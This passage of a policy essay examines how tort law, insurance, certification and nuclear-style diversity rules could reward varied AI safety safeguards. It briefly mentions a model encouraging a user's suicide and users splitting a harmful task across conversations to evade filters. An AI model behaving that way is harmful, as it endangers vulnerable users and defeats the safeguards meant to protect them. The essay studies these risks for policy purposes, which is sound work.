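Gabriel Weil would remove the question of reasonable care for some AI harms. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. It proposes strict liability, larger and more flexible punitive damages, and compulsory insurance. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Weil, the insurance requirements would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and the punitive damages would address risks too large to insure.

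Like Weil, two organisations have supported strict liability, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*. The Legal Priorities Project recommended it to the US Senate for certain harms, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and the Future of Life Institute recommended it to the European Commission for general-purpose AI.

Strict liability removes the penalty on unusual methods because developers don't have to defend their methods in court. In the example, the safer method becomes the cheaper one. A developer can act on its own estimate of the failure rates without persuading a jury that the estimate is right.

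But a developer would not gain financially from using a different method. Suppose two developers each have a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm, and both failing at once does another 200 units because customers have no safe model to switch to. The expected harm is 4 units if they use the same method and always fail together, but about 2 if their failures are independent. Yet each developer expects to pay 1 unit in both cases, unless victims can trace the extra 200 units to the developers and recover it. Much of that extra loss would be purely financial, which negligence law rarely compensates and strict liability might not either. Strict liability could even make methods more alike, since every developer would want to use the method that currently fails least.

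Weil's insurance requirement might do more to encourage varied methods. If both developers failed together, an insurer covering them would have to pay both claims in the same year, so it has a reason to charge more for shared methods.

Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability ignores a model's wider benefits applies here. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim compensation, so it would have a reason to build a model that teaches less well. Weil answers that governments should reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised developer would gain by blocking the particular answers that lead to claims. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular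 circumstances would offset this, and no legislature is likely to design one.

This is a convincing case against strict liability for everything a model does. A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave the programming teacher to negligence law. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the boundary. Risk rises by degrees from a model that finds flaws in simple software, to one that finds them in complicated software, to one that can attack infrastructure on its own, and negligence law already takes degrees of risk into account. As such abilities spread, it may also become right to release some dangerous models, for example to help defenders repair their systems.

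A legislature could address the first of these points by choosing a somewhat arbitrary line, as it does with speed limits. Even a rule limited to a few extreme harms would stop industry custom from counting in the cases where a shared failure would be worst. The rule would not help when a company cannot pay damages, and it would not change ordinary chatbot lawsuits.

In a discussion of the proposal, Weil also conceded that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots (small accidents that reveal a larger danger) without doing much to reduce the danger itself. Weil would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the uninsurable one. To calculate those damages, a court would need a good theory of how catastrophes happen.

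### When the behaviour is enough

Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence but make it easier for some victims to prove. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine, a case would go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly defied legitimate expectations of safe performance. One example is a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. Such behaviour suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

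Product liability has a similar doctrine, which helps people injured by a product that plainly malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan describes a weaker and a stronger version for AI. In the weaker version, jurors may infer negligence from the malfunction. In the stronger one, they must find for the victim unless the developer proves that it was careful.

Under *res ipsa loquitur*, conventional precautions can help a company escape an inference of negligence. Ramakrishnan's version of the doctrine depends on what the model did, so both Alder and Birch would face that inference if their model encouraged a suicide. If juries then found negligence in 50 per cent of accidents with the common method and 70 per cent with the new, safer one, the new method would cost 0.56 against 0.50 for the common one, which is still a disadvantage but a much smaller one.

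The stronger version might help the innovator less, because a developer that has to prove it was careful can do so most easily by showing that it did what every competitor does. Custom could also regain influence through "legitimate expectations," since people's expectations of one company's chatbot come partly from using another's.

Many cases of misuse would fall outside the doctrine, including those of Alder and Birch, whose models answered a series of innocent-looking questions without any obvious malfunction. Ramakrishnan also accepts that the doctrine has a drawback in the cases it does cover. A negligence trial brings out information about how a company behaved, and the resulting damage to its reputation can deter it more than having to pay compensation. The less a victim has to prove, the less of that information a trial will reveal.

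### Keeping internal safety research out of court

None of these changes would remove the incentive not to look for danger, which is older than AI. *Choosing Ignorance*, a Cornell Law Review article on toxic products, explains that a manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, because neither injured people nor government programmes are likely to do the research.

One remedy is a privilege, a rule that lets a company withhold certain documents from the other side in a lawsuit. American law already has similar protections. Most states protect the records of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes, though the patient can still obtain the medical chart and question the staff. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, because that could discourage companies from making them.

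Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. This protects them mainly from their regulator, whereas peer review privileges protect hospitals and doctors from lawsuits. Unlike the lessons NASA publishes, a hospital committee's findings often stay in the hospital.

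A privilege for AI developers would let them measure the figures in the worked example with less legal risk, though it would not change the figures themselves. A company that suspected its message filters were missing a certain attack could test them without creating a document that a future plaintiff could use against it. If the privilege applied only to findings that the company shared with other developers or an outside body, competitors could also learn about the weakness.

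A broad privilege could hide evidence that injured people need for their claims. The Raine family's complaint, for example, depends on what OpenAI allegedly planned and how much of it the company did. A company could also label any awkward email as safety research. A narrower privilege could protect the analysis while leaving test schedules, raw logs and release decisions open to lawyers, as medical charts are.

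Birch would gain less from a privilege than it might hope, because its own tests are the best evidence that its monitoring works, and a court would be very unlikely to let it show jurors the good results while withholding the bad ones. Ramakrishnan calls for regulation instead of relying on a privilege, with the government or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate properly.

The table compares the likely effects of the eight changes.

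| Change | Conformity | Level of care | Disclosure | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only costs and benefits | Lower, if jurors can overcome their suspicion of the unusual | Higher if juries weigh the evidence well | More test results in court | Courts |
| Expert boards approve innovations | Lower for approved methods | Little change | Developers have to explain new methods to a board | Needs a statute |
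| Custom counts only against the defendant | More safeguards in common | Higher | Little change | Courts |
| Two schools of thought | Lower once a method has followers | Could fall, since followers of either school escape liability | Encourages developers to share a method and win supporters | Courts, if they treat developers as professionals |
| Laakmann's process test | Lower | Depends on how closely courts examine the process | More, to people whose consent the developer needs | Probably needs a statute |
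| Strict liability | No legal penalty for differing and no direct reward | Higher, until damages exceed the company's assets | Discourages investigation | Courts in principle, but more likely a statute; compulsory insurance needs one |
| Malfunction doctrine | Slightly lower where a model clearly misbehaves | Higher | Less information from trials | Courts |
| Privilege for safety research | Lower if developers act on flaws they find in common methods | Higher if they act on the findings, lower if victims lose good claims | More investigation, less evidence for victims | In practice, a statute |

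## Which rules outside the courts could reward different methods?

Changing tort law can at most stop juries from penalising a developer for using different methods. A regulator can require them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has done since 1984.

### A second way to shut down a reactor

Operators stop a reactor's chain reaction by inserting control rods into its core. An emergency shutdown is called a scram. In the early 1980s, lost power lines, failed pumps and similar upsets required a reactor's automatic shutdown system to act about ten times a year. If that system failed during an upset, the core could melt.

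On February 25, 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. Operators shut the reactor down by hand after 30 seconds, before any damage. The system had duplicate parts to protect against a fault in any one of them, but a common cause had disabled them together. That July, Minogue (1983) sent the NRC's executive director a staff paper, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, recommending a new rule. The staff accepted that existing systems might cope with several independent faults, but thought they were vulnerable to faults with a common cause.

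The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, depends on the type of reactor:

- Every pressurised water reactor needs equipment, diverse from the main shutdown system, that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine.
- Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox also need a second, diverse shutdown system.
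- Boiling water reactors need a diverse system for inserting the rods, and another that pumps in a boron solution, which can stop the reaction without the rods.

The NRC's diversity requirement applies only from the point where the signal leaves the sensors, so the main system and its backup may share sensors. Any such requirement has to specify how far back two safeguards must differ.

Most of the utilities that commented on the NRC's proposals wanted no rule. NRC staff estimated the cost at $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant and about $525 million in total. That total included a second shutdown system at Westinghouse reactors. The current rule does not require that system, although the failure that hastened the rule happened at Salem, a Westinghouse plant.

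The NRC also chose not to require some diversity that it thought too expensive. A larger boron system that started automatically would have cut the remaining risk at existing boiling water reactors about sevenfold, but it would have cost around $24 million per plant, partly because an accidental start would put boron into the reactor water. The staff kept other costs down by letting the backup equipment meet a lower standard than the main system. For example, the backup equipment did not have to withstand earthquakes, because an earthquake was unlikely to coincide with both an upset and a failure of the main system.

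A similar rule for AI would require each developer to have at least one safeguard that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as its main one. Alder, the hypothetical developer that relies on refusal training and message filters, might have to add long-term monitoring of accounts. But the nuclear rule requires differences only within each plant, so two plants can comply with identical equipment. Developers could likewise all choose the same pair of safeguards and would still fail together.

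### What counts as different

The 1984 rule does not define "diverse". The NRC had to be more precise when plants began replacing their older controls with software, since copies of a program contain the same bugs.

The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires applicants to analyse each way a shared digital fault could disable several systems at once. A diverse backup is acceptable if the applicant documents why the same fault is unlikely to affect it. The backup can do the same job as the main system or a different one, be automatic or manual, and have a lower safety grade if it is reliable enough. Because the test depends on shared causes of failure, two products from rival manufacturers would not pass if both contained the same faulty component.

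The NRC has relaxed the requirement over time. In 2022 Dorman asked the commissioners, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, including designs with no diverse automatic backup. Supporters of the change argued that engineers could now find and control shared software faults by other means. The Commission revised its policy in 2023 and now requires a diverse backup only where such a fault would contribute significantly to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures deal with it.

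In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broader change that would let applicants use alternatives to many of the specific criteria in its licensing rules. According to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a presentation for a public meeting, an applicant would have to show that its alternative was as safe as the original requirement, but would not need the special circumstances that justify an exemption. The agency expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. It is unclear whether the proposal covers the shutdown rule.

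The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC on safety, supported the proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warned that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new vulnerabilities. It also noted that the shutdown rule reflects the weaknesses of the reactors it was written for, so meeting it might not be enough for new designs with different coolants and little operating history. AI regulators would have this problem from the start, because any list of shared faults would be based on models that developers were about to replace.

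Aircraft makers also use dissimilar backups. The Airbus A320's flight controls run on two types of computer, from different manufacturers, with different processors and separately written software. Boeing planned to have three teams write separate versions of the software for the 777's main flight computers, but gave up because the teams had to ask so many questions about the specification that they were no longer independent. It kept three different processors but ran the same program on all of them. Knight and Leveson's students had made the same mistakes even though they worked separately.

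### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete by finding better or cheaper ways to reach the required outcomes, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

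A system of private regulators could produce different methods, because no single authority would decide how to make a model safe. But it works best where the government can measure outcomes, such as accidents per million miles for self-driving cars. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the government would have to judge the private regulators by their reasoning and their tests. If it used the same test for all of them, they would probably all prepare their clients for that test.

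*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The government could authorise any number of bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball considers it essential to have more than one body.

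An unusual developer would do better with several certifiers than with the single expert board that Parchomovsky and Stein suggest, because it would have to persuade only one of them. Birch, the hypothetical developer without message filters, could look for a certifier that understood its monitoring. In the worked example, expected liability is 0.48 for the new method and 0.20 for the common one. Certification would reduce both to zero, at least for misuse. The developer would then have a reason to choose the safer method, because an accident would still bring other losses, such as lost customers.

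The same freedom would let a careless developer look for a lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their complicated securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". They would have to be strong, because a certified developer would have much less to fear from lawsuits over misuse.

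There could also be few certifiers. With about five frontier developers, a certifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of the market. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) also describes a shortage of qualified independent auditors. Certifiers would probably hire people who already test frontier models, many of whom have worked together. Three certifiers hiring from this small group could easily end up with the same standards.

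Ball's scheme is not mainly meant to increase variety. He focuses on frontier developers partly because their practices are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. Most of the things he wants to encourage, such as resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of how people use a model, are goals that leave the technique open. He also wants developers to share information about their safety work. Exchanging it directly could break antitrust law, so he wants a government or private intermediary to do it for them. That would help developers fix shared weaknesses and also spread the same methods.

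### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets a stated standard from liability. If the standard describes the common method, it makes using that method much more attractive. The worked example would then have the same result as when custom is a complete defence, with no liability for the common method.

Ball discusses a rule close to this in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Companies or a standards body would set best practices for AI, and a developer that met them would be effectively safe from lawsuits. Ball thinks this has an advantage over a formal regulator because a start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices, sell its product anyway and rely on liability insurance. But the start-up's premium would have to cover its expected liability, while competitors that followed the best practices would have almost none to insure. Ball admits that the rule would allow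 departures without necessarily encouraging them.

As AI Frontiers explains, California's SB 813 would have protected developers who complied with third-party standards, even if the state had not written those standards into law. As introduced in 2025, the bill had the state's attorney general designate the private bodies that would certify developers. It did not pass that year, and later proposals have called such certifiers independent verification organisations.

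Whether a scheme like this produced variety would depend on how certifiers judged unfamiliar safeguards. Birch could qualify by showing that its monitoring stopped attacks if certifiers had to verify results, but it would probably fail if they had to verify a list of measures that included filters. A checklist also makes it easier for companies to produce paperwork instead of safety, which AI Frontiers warns against as "accountability theatre".

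A legislature could also protect any developer that published a safety framework and followed it. This would not favour one technique over another, because frameworks include so little detail about technique. But a developer could qualify with a weak framework, and the protection would remove much of its remaining reason to do better. The federal RISE Act asks developers to disclose known failures as well as their methods, which would at least let competitors and customers learn from them.

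Ohio has a safe harbour that accepts several security standards. Since November 2018, a business sued over a data breach has had a defence to claims that it lacked reasonable security if it maintains a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The statute names several, including the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards institute, the controls of the Center for Internet Security and the international ISO 27000 standards. Businesses in some regulated sectors, such as health care, can rely on the federal security rules for their sector. The programme must suit the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data.

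The choice among these frameworks is narrower than it looks because they share many controls. NIST even publishes guides that match its own frameworks to the others. A business that switches frameworks may change its documents more than its defences. But much of the guidance describes what a business should achieve, such as detecting intruders, and lets it choose the product. Two Ohio companies could therefore follow the same framework with different tools, or follow different frameworks and both buy the security program that crashed in July 2024.

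There is little evidence of how the Ohio law has affected the number of breaches or the variety of defences. Other states, including Utah and Connecticut, passed related laws in 2021, so a researcher could compare states as Frakes did with doctors. The study would need records of which security measures businesses used, because breach counts alone would not show whether their defences had become more alike.

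Copying Ohio's law for AI would be difficult for now. Ohio's drafters could choose among mature frameworks that different organisations had written for different users. The safety frameworks of the largest AI developers contain nearly the same elements, and METR helped to shape many of them. A statute that accepted any of five such frameworks would therefore give developers little choice of method.

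### Asking for proof and leaving the method open

A regulator can instead require a developer to prove that its system is safe enough and leave the method to the developer. This proof usually takes the form of a safety case, which OpenAI has begun to use internally. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Each operator has to identify the major hazards on its own installation and show how it controls them.

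Under this rule, Alder and Birch would both have to state what could go wrong, why their safeguards would prevent it and what evidence supports that claim. Alder could not answer by pointing out that everybody uses filters, and would have to address users who split a harmful task across conversations. A regulator's acceptance would also help Birch in court, as a favourable outside assessment would.

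Companies do not always want this freedom. In 1981 the NRC published competing versions of its shutdown rule for comment. The staff's version set performance criteria and would have required each plant to show by analysis that it met them. The utilities' version listed specific equipment for each type of reactor. Most commenters thought the staff's approach was too open-ended, because the analyses could be long and expensive. The NRC adopted the utilities' approach, with additions, although the staff acknowledged that a prescriptive rule would discourage plants from looking for better solutions. A frontier developer in a hurry to release a model might also prefer a list of required measures.

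Safety cases can also converge. Once a regulator has accepted one argument, the next company's cheapest option is to reuse it. The NRC has asked for ideas on making it easier for applicants to adopt alternatives that it has already approved for others. That would save money, but it would also lead plants towards the same alternatives.

The quality of a safety case depends on who examines it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI regulator would need staff who could find flaws in an argument that the developer's own engineers believed, possibly about a technique no other developer used. Unfamiliar safeguards would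 take longer to examine, so a regulator with too few experts would favour the common ones.

### Paying for neglected methods

Public money can fund methods that no company has a commercial reason to develop. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15 million, gives grants to researchers working on how to keep advanced AI systems under control. It has invited proposals from fields such as economics, cryptography and the theory of computation, whose researchers do not usually work at frontier developers.

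Grants reduce two of the disadvantages of an unusual method, though they do not make any developer adopt the results. Outside researchers can build up evidence before a company has to rely on it, including the tens of thousands of trials it could take to show that one safeguard fails slightly less often than another. They can also testify, so the supporters of Birch's monitoring would no longer all be Birch's employees, which would matter to a court deciding whether a method had a respectable following. Grants can also preserve the skills behind a neglected method.

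Funders can narrow research too, if they all consult the same few experts about what is promising. One remedy is to ask applicants which conditions would make existing methods fail but not theirs. Dung and Mai's list of failure conditions is a crude starting point. Funders who scored proposals this way would usually rate a modest improvement to human feedback below early work on a technique with different weaknesses, even if the improvement were more likely to succeed.

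### What insurers could charge for similarity

Insurance could reward different methods directly, because failures that happen together cost a shared insurer more. Suppose one insurer covers five developers, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of an accident that costs the insurer 100. Expected claims are 2 per developer per year, whether or not the accidents tend to happen together. But the insurer also has to hold enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. Suppose that capital costs it 10 per cent a year.

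If the developers' failures are independent, an insurer holding 200 would fall short in about one year in 13,000. If the developers always fail together, it needs to hold 500, and would use all of it about once in 50 years.

| Arrangement | Capital needed | Yearly premium per developer |
|---|---|---|
| One insurer, five developers that fail independently | 200 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| One insurer, five developers that fail together | 500 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
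| Five insurers with one developer each | 100 each | 2 + 10 = 12 |

The independent developers pay half as much for the same average number of accidents. They get that discount only if they share an insurer, or if their insurers pass the risk on to the same reinsurer, because an insurer with one client has no reason to care whether that client resembles other developers.

The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows how the developers' failures are related. An insurer without a record of claims may not know this, and could push developers towards conformity instead. Regulators could help by giving insurers the results of shared tests. No insurer would cover the largest catastrophes in full, though. Ball mentions a possible model, the nuclear industry's federally supported scheme, in which American reactor owners must help to pay if the damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds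 that plant's insurance. Such a pool gives companies a strong interest in each other's safety, but they may try to protect themselves by insisting on common practices.

### Measuring difference and setting a floor

Any rule that rewards diversity needs a way to measure it, such as examining the designs. Guidance written for the NRC in 1994 distinguishes six kinds of diversity, and the table applies them to a pair of AI safeguards.

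| Kind of diversity | Question about two safeguards | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Do they rest on different technical approaches? | Refusal training and removing dangerous material from training data |
| Functional | Do they do different jobs? | Blocking an answer and suspending an account |
| Signal | Do they use different information? | The text of one message and weeks of account activity |
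| Software | Did programmers write them separately? | Two filters with no shared code |
| Equipment | Do they depend on different products? | Filters built on models from two suppliers |
| Human | Did different people design and check them? | Separate teams with separate reviewers |

A company could satisfy the last three without gaining much. Filters from two suppliers whose teams had no contact may still miss the same disguised request if both check one message at a time.

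The regulator should therefore also measure failures. It could run the same 10,000 attacks against two developers' systems and count how many succeed against both. If each system lets through 500, or 5 per cent, and the failures are independent, about 25 attacks should succeed against both. If 300 did, the systems would share weaknesses, even if their designs differed. But the regulator would have to distinguish shared weaknesses from attacks that are hard for every system to stop, a problem Jo and colleagues found with exam questions. A developer should not lose credit for a weakness that no known method avoids.

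The list of attacks that work against several companies would be very dangerous if it leaked, so the regulator would have to keep it secret. It could tell each developer only which attacks to fix and how much its failures overlapped with those of other developers.

Overlap is also a bad target on its own, since a developer can reduce it by adopting an unusual but weak method. Suppose two developers use the same method, which fails 1 per cent of the time, always for both at once. If one of them switches to an independent method that fails 10 per cent of the time, the chance that both fail drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent. A regulator that looked only at joint failures would reward the switch.

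The nuclear rule avoids this because the backup equipment is added to a main shutdown system that must still meet the full safety standard, so no operator can use an unusual backup to excuse a poor main system. An equivalent rule for AI would set a minimum standard for every developer and give credit for diversity only above it. If the regulator rejected any method that failed more than 2 per cent of the time, the second developer's switch could raise the chance of at least one failure to about 3 per cent at most, and both would fail no more than 0.02 per cent of the time.

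The floor should set a required result, such as a limit on how many attacks may succeed, along with duties to test, report incidents and warn competitors about weaknesses. If it required message filters instead, it would turn the present custom into law. Its tests also have to change over time, as the car crash tests did.

A common minimum standard with varied methods above it suits both kinds of danger. The minimum matters most, and should be very high, where one failure anywhere is enough to cause the harm, while variety matters most where people need a backup. A regulator could therefore require nearly uniform protection for a few extreme capabilities and encourage variety in everything else.
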